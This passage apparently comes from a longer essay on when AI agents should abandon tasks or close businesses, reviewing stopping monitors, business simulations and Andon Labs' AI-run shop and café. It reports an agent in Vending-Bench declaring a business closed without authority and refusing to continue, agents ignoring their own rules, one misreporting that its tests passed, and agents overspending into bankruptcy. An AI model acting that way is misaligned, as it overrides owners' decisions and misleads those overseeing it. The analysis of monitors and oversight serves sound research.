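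An agent can see from the start that a tool is missing, but most enterprises fail gradually. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. All five models underestimated the amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

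These late warnings could still save money. If each run had ended the first time the model declared the task impossible, the failed runs would have used 28 to 64 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for, but the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have stopped 124 of its 215 failing runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 62 of 169. But GPT-5.2 Instant also gave more false warnings, declaring the task impossible at 6.6 percent of the turns it judged in successful runs, compared with 2.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

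The token savings are probably smaller in practice. Lin and colleagues did not subtract the tokens needed to ask the question at every turn. Some of the largest savings also came from a simulated warehouse, where the researchers set the targets so that half could not be met. In a business where most targets are achievable, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

### A monitor trained on finished runs

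*StopLoss* leaves the decision about when to stop to a small separate model that monitors an agent as it repairs software. To train this model, the researchers collected finished runs on 4,867 tasks and used hidden tests to determine which had succeeded. They cut each run into short windows and labelled every window from a failed run "abort". They labelled windows from successful runs "deliver" if they came from the last two steps and "continue" otherwise.

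The labels are crude, because the first window of a failed run is labelled "abort" even if the agent could still have recovered. But they require nothing beyond the tests, and with 61,315 windows the monitor can learn which patterns tend to precede failure. The labels also don't penalise slowness, since a long and expensive run that eventually passes counts as a success.

During a new run, the monitor checks the agent at step 5 and every third step after that. Its input is the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results. Five trained copies of the monitor each assign a probability to "abort", one of the three labels, and the failure score is the average of those probabilities. The run ends if the score reaches a threshold.

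The researchers set the threshold using successful runs that the monitor had not been trained on. They took each run's highest score at any check, because a single high score is enough to end a run, and chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5 percent of these runs. For GPT models they had 90 such runs, so the threshold could stop at most four. Like Wald's error limits, this caps the rate of false stops, but the cap holds only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

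They tested the monitor on two sets of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. The agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, larger models judged the same windows. The table shows results for the small monitor in all four settings and for Claude Opus 5 in the two where it was a judge.

| Tasks and agent | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures caught | Cost per solved task |
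|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | Small monitor | 303 of 306 (99.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Small monitor | 326 of 326 (100%) | 0 of 99 (0%) | +0.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 312 of 326 (95.7%) | 32 of 99 (32.3%) | +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | Small monitor | 104 of 144 (72.2%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Small monitor | 98 of 107 (91.6%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) | −30.6% |
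| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 102 of 107 (95.3%) | 33 of 106 (31.1%) | −26.5% |

On Verified, the monitor rarely intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped nine of 425 runs, three of which would have succeeded. It still saved money because it stopped a few expensive failing runs before they had incurred most of their cost.

On Pro with the same agent, it stopped 70 runs, of which 40 would have succeeded. The threshold was meant to lose 5 percent of successes but lost 28 percent. *StopLoss* suggests that longer runs contributed, because each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. An owner who applies a stopping threshold from one kind of business to another could make the same mistake without noticing.

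Two cases show why the scores are unreliable. One agent repeatedly tried to recover a broken terminal session, and the monitor gave the agent a failure score of 0.955, but its repair later passed the tests. Another agent reported that its own tests had passed and it was ready to finish. Its score never rose above 0.550, but its repair failed.

### When stopping early pays

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 50 succeed, so each success costs $2. A monitor that costs $5 in total saves $20 by stopping some runs early, but five of those runs would have succeeded. The remaining 45 successes cost $85, or $1.89 each. If the monitor cost $15 instead, each success would cost $2.11, more than the $2 it costs when every run finishes.

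In general, let g be the share of spending that early stops avoid, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and r the share of successes lost. The new cost per success, divided by the old one, is

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 only when g > m + r, meaning the spending avoided exceeds the cost of monitoring plus the successes lost.

Claude Opus 5 failed this test on Verified even though it was the best at recognising failures. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When *StopLoss* compared checks at similar levels of spending, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.747 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and the small monitor scored 0.561. But each check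 by Claude Opus 5 cost about 8 cents, more than 300 times as much as a check by the small monitor. Its stops avoided 16.0 percent of the spending on runs, but its checks cost 44.9 percent of that spending. On Pro, where its checks were cheap relative to the runs, it cut the cost per success by 26.5 percent.

The break-even condition counts a lost success as worth only what an average success costs to produce. If a success is worth k times that much, the successes lost are worth k·r of the original spending, and the monitor pays for itself only if

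g > m + k·r

On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, g − m is about 45 percent and r is 28 percent, so the monitor is worth using only if a solved task is worth less than about 1.6 times its average cost. The limit is about 4.3 times the average cost on Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5 times on Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The choice of monitor also depends on k. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the small monitor gives a lower cost per success than Claude Opus 5, but it loses nine successes, while Claude Opus 5 loses five. Once a success is worth more than about 1.7 times its average cost, Claude Opus 5 is the better choice, even though its checks cost over 100 times as much. These figures are rough because the Pro tasks came from only three software projects, but they show that a costly, careful review makes more sense as the value lost to a false stop rises.

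### How early failure becomes predictable

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from an agent's hidden states instead of its visible behaviour, using probes, which are simple statistical models that turn a hidden state into a failure score. Three small models played a crafting game and shopped in a simulated online store. In the crafting game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round, when visible behaviour was still barely informative.

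A run had to pass a check after each of its first six rounds. If two checks each let through 98 percent of the runs that would succeed, together they let through 96 to 98 percent, depending on whether they stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a limit on false stops for the run as a whole and searched for the best way to divide it among the checks. With a target of keeping 90 percent of successes, the best case saved 60.2 percent of the tokens, while a single check at the best round saved 40.1 percent. With a target of 95 percent, the best case saved 45.0 percent.

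The method also shows how much evidence it takes to guarantee few false stops. If a stopping rule keeps a share ρ of the runs that would succeed, the chance that it keeps n of them in a row is ρⁿ. Being 95 percent confident that ρ is at least 0.99 therefore takes 299 successful runs without a false stop, because that is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. For ρ of at least 0.98, it takes 149. When Ruan and colleagues had few successes to learn from, as with a weak model in a simulated household, their method stopped almost nothing and saved only 1 to 4 percent.

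Failure may be much harder to predict on longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult web research questions, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The agents reported their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each word. At the end of a run, reported confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run or reached 0.70 after 90 percent of it, and combining the signals did not help.

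Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how agents change direction. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average number of changes was 8.5. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over its first four searches. In the fourth, the agent combined the clues, which led it to the right man at the next step, and its confidence rose to 85 percent. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

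The agents were also far too confident. Halfway through, they reported 77 percent confidence on average, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. A rule that predicted failure whenever confidence was below 80 percent was right 68 percent of the time, hardly better than the 62 percent from predicting failure for every run. A monitor also could not check confidence at the halfway point, as the analysis did, because nobody knows when a run is halfway through until it has finished.

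The two studies don't contradict each other, because Ruan and colleagues read hidden states in short tasks, while Li and colleagues tested confidence and word probabilities in long ones. Hidden-state probes might work better on long research tasks too, but an owner who rents a model through a company's interface usually can't see its hidden states.

How well a model's confidence predicts the outcome also depends on the kind of task. When Li and colleagues tested three of the models on command-line work, confidence halfway through had an AUROC of between 0.655 and 0.781. They suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake persists, while an abandoned web search leaves nothing behind. A bad lease or a damaged reputation also stays with a shop, so early trouble might predict failure better there than in research, though this is a conjecture.

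For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more correct answers in a similar number of steps than interrupting the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. The advice applies only if finishing a run takes few resources and another run is possible.

### Quitting as a safety measure

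An agent may also have reason to quit a task it could complete, because completing it might do harm. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one example, an agent has to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

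Some agents got no instructions about quitting, some were told they could quit, and some were told they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while telling them they must quit in those cases raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

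The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks quit under the explicit instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, partly because its helpfulness score had little room to fall. The score was only about 1 to begin with, which on the grading scale means a small chance of having done what the user wanted. The grading instructions also gave credit for a clear explanation of why the agent couldn't proceed. And because the scenarios were designed to be ambiguous and risky, quitting was often the right choice. The experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a clear and safe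 task.

Quitting in this sense also differs from winding down an enterprise. An agent that refuses to send the Bitcoin leaves it where it was, and the user can clarify the request and ask again. But if an agent stops running a shop, the rent is still due and customers are still waiting for their orders. The closest equivalent for a shop would be to leave the uncertain step undone, continue the routine work and ask the owner. An instruction to "quit when in doubt" could do harm if an agent took it to mean closing the shop.

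### From agent runs to enterprises

A stopped software run can usually start again from the same files, so stopping one by mistake requires roughly one more run. Reopening a closed shop requires a new lease, new staff and new customers, which makes k, the value of a success relative to its cost, much more important.

Suppose a chain tests 100 new shops at $30,000 each, and 20 of them would succeed. A monitor that performed as well as the small monitor did on Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna would save the chain about $1.4 million after its own costs, but it would close five or six of the 20 good shops. If a successful shop is worth $200,000, those closures would lose the chain about $1.1 million, so the monitor would still be worth using. If a successful shop is worth $1 million, the loss would be about $5.6 million, and the chain would be much better off without the monitor.

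Most enterprises also lack anything like a hidden test. A software repair passes or fails on a known date, but a shop that is losing money in its first year may be profitable in its third. An owner could define success in advance, such as a profit in the twelfth month, and label old records accordingly. But shops that closed in month five would have no label, and counting them as failures would train the monitor to repeat earlier decisions to close, including the wrong ones.

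Few owners have enough cases to test a stopping rule well. If a rule would have kept open all ten of an owner's successful shops, the owner could be 95 percent confident only that it would keep open at least 74 percent of such shops. That much uncertainty makes the rule a poor basis for closing shops automatically.

It could still be useful for deciding when to ask. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, 40 of the 70 stops (57 percent) were mistakes. If a shop monitor's alarms were wrong that often, and the reviewer and delay were the same as in the earlier sign-off example, it would be worth asking the owner before closing whenever a mistaken closure would permanently destroy more than about $1,900. That threshold does not count the reviewer's time.

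## Simulated companies run by models

Simulated companies reproduce the slow and uncertain feedback of a real business. An agent pays for advertising this week, wins customers next month and finds out later whether they renew, with random variation at every step. Researchers can also run the same company many times and count every dollar, which owners of real businesses cannot do.

### A closure that nobody ordered

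*Vending-Bench*, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025), is an early example. An agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It ordered stock by email, restocked the machine and paid a fee of $2 a day. The run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, assumed that an order had arrived before it had, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rule, thinking that ten days without sales would end the run. It then declared the business closed. The simulator had no action for closing a business, so it kept charging the daily fee, which the model took for theft and tried to report to the FBI. When it received a message to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business no longer existed.

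The agent stopped because of a factual error, which it could have corrected by waiting a few days, at $2 a day, and checking the stock again. It also had no authority to close the business, and it didn't ask anyone. Announcing the closure didn't wind the business down, because the fee was still due and the goods were still on their way. In a real business, the owner would have been left with an unattended machine and a growing bill.

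It was a single run, and the same model made a profit in most of its others. Newer models do much better on the successor, Vending-Bench 2. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five runs of 365 days, with its balance growing steadily after some early ups and downs.

Vending-Bench also gives agents quick feedback. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *YC-Bench* that an agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day. Deciding whether to give up is harder when spending takes weeks to show results.

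### A company worth running

In Chen and colleagues' CEO-Bench test, an agent runs a subscription software company for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund development and negotiate with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and social media posts. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

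Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run above $1 million. The table compares some of the results with closing on the first day and with spending nothing.

| Agent or policy | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
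| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Closing on day one (not an option) | $1 million | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Spending nothing | probably at least $335,000 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

The figure for spending nothing is an estimate. Advertising, development, support and research are optional, and computing costs depend on how much customers use the product. A company with no customers therefore has only one unavoidable cost, a daily fee for server capacity. Chen and colleagues do not give the fee for the lowest level of capacity. But near the end of its best run, when its company had about 7,000 customers, Claude Fable 5 wrote a cash forecast that listed capacity at $9,310 a week, or $1,330 a day. At that rate, 500 days would cost $665,000 and leave $335,000. A company with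 no customers should need no more capacity than that, so it would probably have more than $335,000 left.

Even in their best runs, 12 of the 16 models ended with less than the $335,000 an agent would have kept by doing nothing. The most successful of the 12 had $75,000 left, less than a quarter of that amount.

Doing nothing would still have been a poor choice, because the company could make a lot of money. The fixed rule kept prices constant, spent $6,000 a day on development for one group of customers and, from day 20, spent $750 a day on advertising to them. It also adjusted server capacity to match recent use. Closing on the first day would have yielded almost $15 million less than following this rule.

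But the rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed that the models faced and reported the best one. The rule also placed its advertising using the simulator's own table of which channels work best, while the models had to work that out from sales records. The rule's result shows that the market was worth staying in, but it doesn't show that a simple rule would beat a capable agent in an unfamiliar market.

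Early losses were a poor guide to which companies would succeed. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had only about $626,000 left by day 30, after spending heavily on growth. A rule to close after losing a third of the capital would have ended this run within a month, yet it became the most successful run by any model. Grok 4.20 also lost money early, but it went bankrupt after 36 days on average.

Forecasts may be a better guide. Chen and colleagues had each agent predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. This evidence is weak because it covers only five models, but an owner could easily ask for such forecasts and check them before deciding whether to keep funding an agent.

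### Three retreats

In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol won customers faster than the other leading models, then let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. It finished with $11.31 million. Letting the customers go could have been a sound exit under the scoring rules. Customers pay every 30 days, so each could have made only two or three more payments in the last 80 days, and keeping them would have required spending on quality and support. Without customers, those 80 days would have cost about $106,000 in capacity fees at $1,330 a day, or less at a cheaper capacity level.

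Claude Fable 5 kept customers into the final week and ended with $1.3 million more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it served mainly a different group of customers, so we can't infer from the difference what GPT-5.6 Sol's customers would have brought in if it had kept them. It is also unclear to what extent GPT-5.6 Sol chose to let them go or tried to keep them and failed. To find out, researchers could restart the simulation from a saved copy at, say, day 350, once with an instruction to keep investing and once without, and compare the final cash.

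Claude Opus 4.8 also built a large customer base early, then switched to collecting cash and had no customers left by the middle of the 500-day simulation. It more than doubled its starting money, which was much better than never opening. But it may have stopped too early, because it had the time and cash for another attempt at growth, and the fixed rule's result suggests that there was money to be made.

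Claude Opus 4.7's retreat is the hardest to defend. Its notes show that it decided early to spend less, wait and protect its cash, yet its best run ended with about $71,000. It had already spent money on growth, then cut back while the company's costs continued. If the model was right that the company had no future, closing then would have saved the owner the remaining costs, and if it was wrong, cutting back gave up the growth that might have paid for the earlier spending. Cutting back could have been sensible if the model had been waiting for particular evidence, since waiting has option value only when the agent expects to learn something.

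### Losing money without going bankrupt

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market, where they competed for the same customers for 500 days. Each company sold three products and started with $500,000 in cash, plus stock with a liquidation value of $16,000. The agent running each company could change its plans once a week. A company's score was its final cash plus the liquidation value of any remaining stock, minus the initial $516,000.

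A company that closed on the first day and sold its stock would score zero. In the main experiment, 145 of 216 companies, about two thirds, scored below zero and would have done better to close at once, had that been possible.

Only 16 companies went bankrupt. Unavoidable overhead was $400 a day, so the initial cash could cover it for 1,250 days, far longer than the simulation. An owner who intervened only at bankruptcy would have missed at least 129 of the 145 companies that lost money.

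Yan and colleagues also tested a policy called No Action, which kept the initial prices and spent nothing on advertising or development. Despite the name, these companies still sold goods and automatically reordered stock. Yan and colleagues do not report the policy's average score, but it can be calculated from their comparisons. Over eight runs with one random seed, No Action scored about $114,000 less than a fixed operating rule that averaged about −$55,500, so No Action averaged about −$169,000.

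A company that stopped reordering would be closer to doing nothing. Its overhead for 500 days would be $200,000. If it sold all its opening stock at list price, it would receive $81,000 and score about −$135,000, before small costs for storage and faulty goods. If it sold nothing, storage would cost another $18,000 and the score would be −$218,000.

| Agent or policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 |
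| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 |
| Closing on day one (not an option) | $0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 |
| Never reordering stock | −$135,000 to −$218,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 |
| No Action (one seed) | −$169,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao Seed 1.8 lost more on average than No Action, a company that sold nothing for 500 days. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than No Action but worse than closing on the first day. An evaluation that compared agents only with No Action would make these three look useful, even though an owner would have been better off without a company.

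GPT-6 Astra made a profit in all 24 of its runs, partly by cutting what it didn't need. In one run it noted on day 147 that it had more capacity than its customers required, so it moved down a level. The change cost $1,000 and took a week, then saved $130 a day for the remaining 346 days, or about $45,000. In another run it cancelled an expansion after a week and recovered $6,600 of the $12,000 it had paid. An agent prone to the sunk-cost effect might have finished the expansion to avoid wasting the other $5,400.

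Qwen 3.8 Max set small stopping rules for itself by writing down in advance when it would reverse a decision. For example, after lowering one product's price from $47 to $40, it raised the price again when sales missed the target it had set. But the model lost money in 13 of its 24 runs, and Yan and colleagues found such rules in both the losing and the profitable runs. A reversal rule limits the damage from one bad experiment, but it can't make up for weak demand.

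Some bankruptcies resulted from sudden overspending more than from keeping a company open too long. On day 105 of one run, Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The next day the company spent $469,372 on stock, using that day's sales revenue and all but $57 of its $467,095 in cash. It went bankrupt on day 110, two days before the agent could next change its plans, while holding stock with a liquidation value of about $152,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro bankrupted a company in three days by setting its development and marketing budgets to a combined $138,450 a day. Neither agent had decided to end its company. A spending limit or a sign-off on unusually large orders could have prevented both failures.

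### When doing nothing is fatal

Inaction was costly but survivable in CEO-Bench and CEO Arena. In two other simulations, it led to bankruptcy.

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 11 models manage the finances of a lending company for 132 months in a simulator called EnterpriseArena. The company started with $15 million. Each month the agent could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or pass. Only 16 percent of runs survived to the end. GPT-5.4 chose to pass in 99.1 percent of months and ran out of cash after 43 months on average. Two experienced finance professionals both kept the company running to the end. They updated the accounts in most months and raised money early, before the economy worsened.

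In GPT-5.4's failures, the company's cash peaked at an average of $38.9 million before it ran out. An owner with the right to close the company might have kept much of that money by closing near the peak, though someone would have had to recognise that conditions were about to change.

In YC-Bench, an agent runs a company for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it can't dismiss. If each employee earned the middle of their salary range, payroll would be roughly $47,000 a month, and a company that took on no work would run out of money at about the fifth payroll. Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and three finished with more than $1 million.

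Two of the failures show that an agent can recognise a problem and still carry on. Grok 4.20 wrote that its money would last only another month, then accepted work from a client for whom it had never completed a job successfully. It also left one job unfinished, without cancelling it, for the 81 days until the company went bankrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on its next turn. An owner who asks an agent to write a stopping rule should therefore have separate software enforce it, or at least check that the agent follows it.

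### No way to return the money

None of these four simulators lets an agent close the company and return the remaining money. YC-Bench's instructions require the agent to always have active tasks. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online seller that can at least sell off weak stock and use the proceeds for something else. But its fixed daily overhead is meant to make idle capital costly, and 51 percent of runs still lost money.

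A simulator that gives an agent no way to close a company can reward it for staying open when a real owner would want it to recommend closing. If a company in CEO Arena earns $300 a day before $400 in daily overhead, trading loses $100 a day and standing idle loses $400, so the agent should keep trading. A real owner who could end the lease and recover the assets would lose nothing more after paying the cost of closing, and should probably close. A model trained on such simulations could learn to stop too late.

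Scoring on final cash leads to the opposite error near the end of a run. In CEO-Bench, loyal customers and a good product are worth nothing after day 500, so an agent gains by cutting any spending that won't pay back in time. In one CEO Arena run, GPT-6 Astra stopped reordering stock with ten days left. Its cash rose by about $34,000 as it sold what it had, and its final score was about $68,000. The same decision would be a serious mistake in a shop that was going to stay open.

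EnterpriseArena avoids this problem, but an agent could raise its score by keeping a large, unprofitable business alive until the final month. A surviving company's score is its cash plus five times its last year's revenue, minus a small charge for using tools, so an extra dollar of revenue adds five dollars whether or not it is profitable.

A known end date also removes much of the uncertainty that makes stopping difficult. In the earlier shop example, how long the agent should wait for a first order depended heavily on how long a success would last. An agent in CEO Arena knows exactly how long that is. The largest research projects there take a median of 150 days, so one started on day 400 will probably finish too late to help. The agent can reject it based on the date alone, whereas a real owner would have to estimate how long the market will last.

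The bankruptcy rules in CEO-Bench add another distortion. An agent with $30,000 left can't lose more than that, however many customers or suppliers its failure would harm, so it has little reason not to gamble. Ranking models by their best run makes this worse because it ignores the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second despite going bankrupt in two of three runs. Its average final cash was still about $3.8 million, which might satisfy an owner with many companies but not one who had put all their savings into one.

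The simulators test even less about who should decide. The agents have no owner to consult about closing, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real finance chief may work with a board of directors. An agent that shut down a profitable line of business without approval would score the same as one that got approval first, or better if approval took time. This is a large gap, since agents that run real shops do have owners.

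Researchers could fix much of this by changing the rules. They could add an action that closes the company, pays its debts and returns the remaining money to a simulated owner, who would have to approve the closure first. They could also hide the end date. If each day had a one in 500 chance of being the last, runs would still average 500 days, but an agent could no longer time its final orders to a known end date. The company might run for several years, so the agent would have a reason to keep good customers and to close early if it couldn't find any.

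## Closures, dismissals and deletions by deployed agents

A few AI agents now run businesses with rent to pay, human staff and an owner who could close them. The best documented belong to Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind the Vending-Bench simulation. Other agents write software for companies and have access to their real data. The records of both groups show what agents do when a mistake means someone loses money or a job.

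### A shop that has never made a profit

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna spent about $13,000 in the first month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter's account of a visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

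The shop's loss differs from the $40,000 that has gone, because some of that money bought stock and fittings that still have a liquidation value, and Andon Labs may be paying the rent or the wages separately. At the same rate of about $7,300 a month, the remaining money will last until around May 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends.

SFGate also reported that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna uses. This matters more to a decision about closing than the $40,000 does, because the token bill stops when the agent stops, while Andon Labs probably owes the rent whether or not the shop opens. With sales this low, the shop would lose money even if the rent and staff were free.

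The owner could fix that without closing the shop by using a cheaper model, running the agent less often, or letting the staff manage. Felix, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. An agent considering whether its shop should close should therefore also consider whether the shop could run without it, though it may be badly placed to judge that.

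### Who may close it

According to Sources, Luna decides the shop's stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring. Sources does not list closing the shop among those decisions. Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the staff, so only Andon Labs can end those contracts. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, Luna writes as though it carried the whole responsibility, calling a possible failure of the store "my failure", but the SFGate reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions.

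Stan notes that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. That rule covers conduct, but none of these accounts gives a loss, date or sales figure at which anyone would close the shop.

Andon Labs may have good reasons to keep open a shop that loses money. It says it never expected a profit, and it gets research results and publicity from the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the company. In September Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, so the shop also advertises a product.

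But this leaves Luna with an instruction that doesn't match its principal's aims. An agent that took the order to make a profit seriously could correctly conclude that the shop should close and still be wrong about what its owner wants. No amount of sales data would reveal the mistake, so the agent would have to ask the owner.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

The only well-documented case of Luna ending something is its dismissal of a shop worker in August 2026. According to TechFeed, Luna had written an employee handbook six days before the worker was hired. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

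The worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, with nobody else on duty, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Barmann also describes a snack run on the company card. Luna approved it and then forbade it, but the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because going out would have left the shop unattended.

If the late arrivals were spread evenly, the third came around the fourth shift. Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action under the contract because the handbook was no longer in its memory. It had also formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, so even if it had remembered the rule, it would have applied it to a record missing most of the evidence. As with the broken rules in YC-Bench, separate software could have helped by counting late openings and flagging the problem within about the first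 two weeks.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually intervened by asking Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to think about whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that someone dismiss the worker in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026).

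Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner, so Luna was late by the company's own judgment. Luna then erred in the other direction by quickly recommending a replacement who, Barmann reports, had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

The case is weak evidence about how an agent would use a power to dismiss. The question about the right fit hinted at the answer, and the company that asked it also reviewed the reply. A reviewer who has already suggested a decision is unlikely to catch a mistake in it. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. Reports disagree about which version of Claude Luna was using, but the replays make a quirk of one model a less likely explanation. They don't separate the effect of the worker's record from the effect of the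 prompt. A better test would keep the prompt and change the record. If the models also dismissed someone who had been late for two of 23 shifts, the prompt would be the main cause of the verdict.

Formally, the decision was Andon Labs's. The company employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though it adds "for now" (Fortune, 2026). It also started the process. Luna supplied the handbook, an incomplete record and a recommendation, which it made only after a reminder.

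### The café in Stockholm

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of a little over $21,000. In May, the Associated Press reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. It had therefore spent at least $16,000, or about $22,000 if it had also spent its takings. Much of this went on one-time setup costs, so these early figures are weak evidence of whether the café could cover its costs.

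According to the newest figures, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in the autumn, and Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the revenue on many days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

If each sale leaves $5 after ingredients, a barista costs $150 a day and tokens cost $60 a day, the café would need 42 sales a day to cover the costs that closing would save, not counting rent. These figures are invented, but with fewer than ten sales a day the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The café also produces evidence every day, unlike the shop that waited ten weeks for an order, so after seven months the agent has plenty.

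It is still uncertain whether a change such as a new menu or earlier opening hours could multiply sales by four or five. Unless Mona is going to try one, there is little reason to wait another month.

The budget doesn't seem to have worked as a limit either. At $150 a day, less than $5,000 would pay one barista for about seven weeks, yet the café was still open six months later. Andon Labs has probably added money or paid some of the costs itself. An owner is free to do that, but closing when a fixed sum runs out is a simple stopping rule, and it fails if the owner adds money without asking whether the café should stay open. In May, the Associated Press wrote that it was unclear how long the experiment would last.

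### Orders from people with no authority

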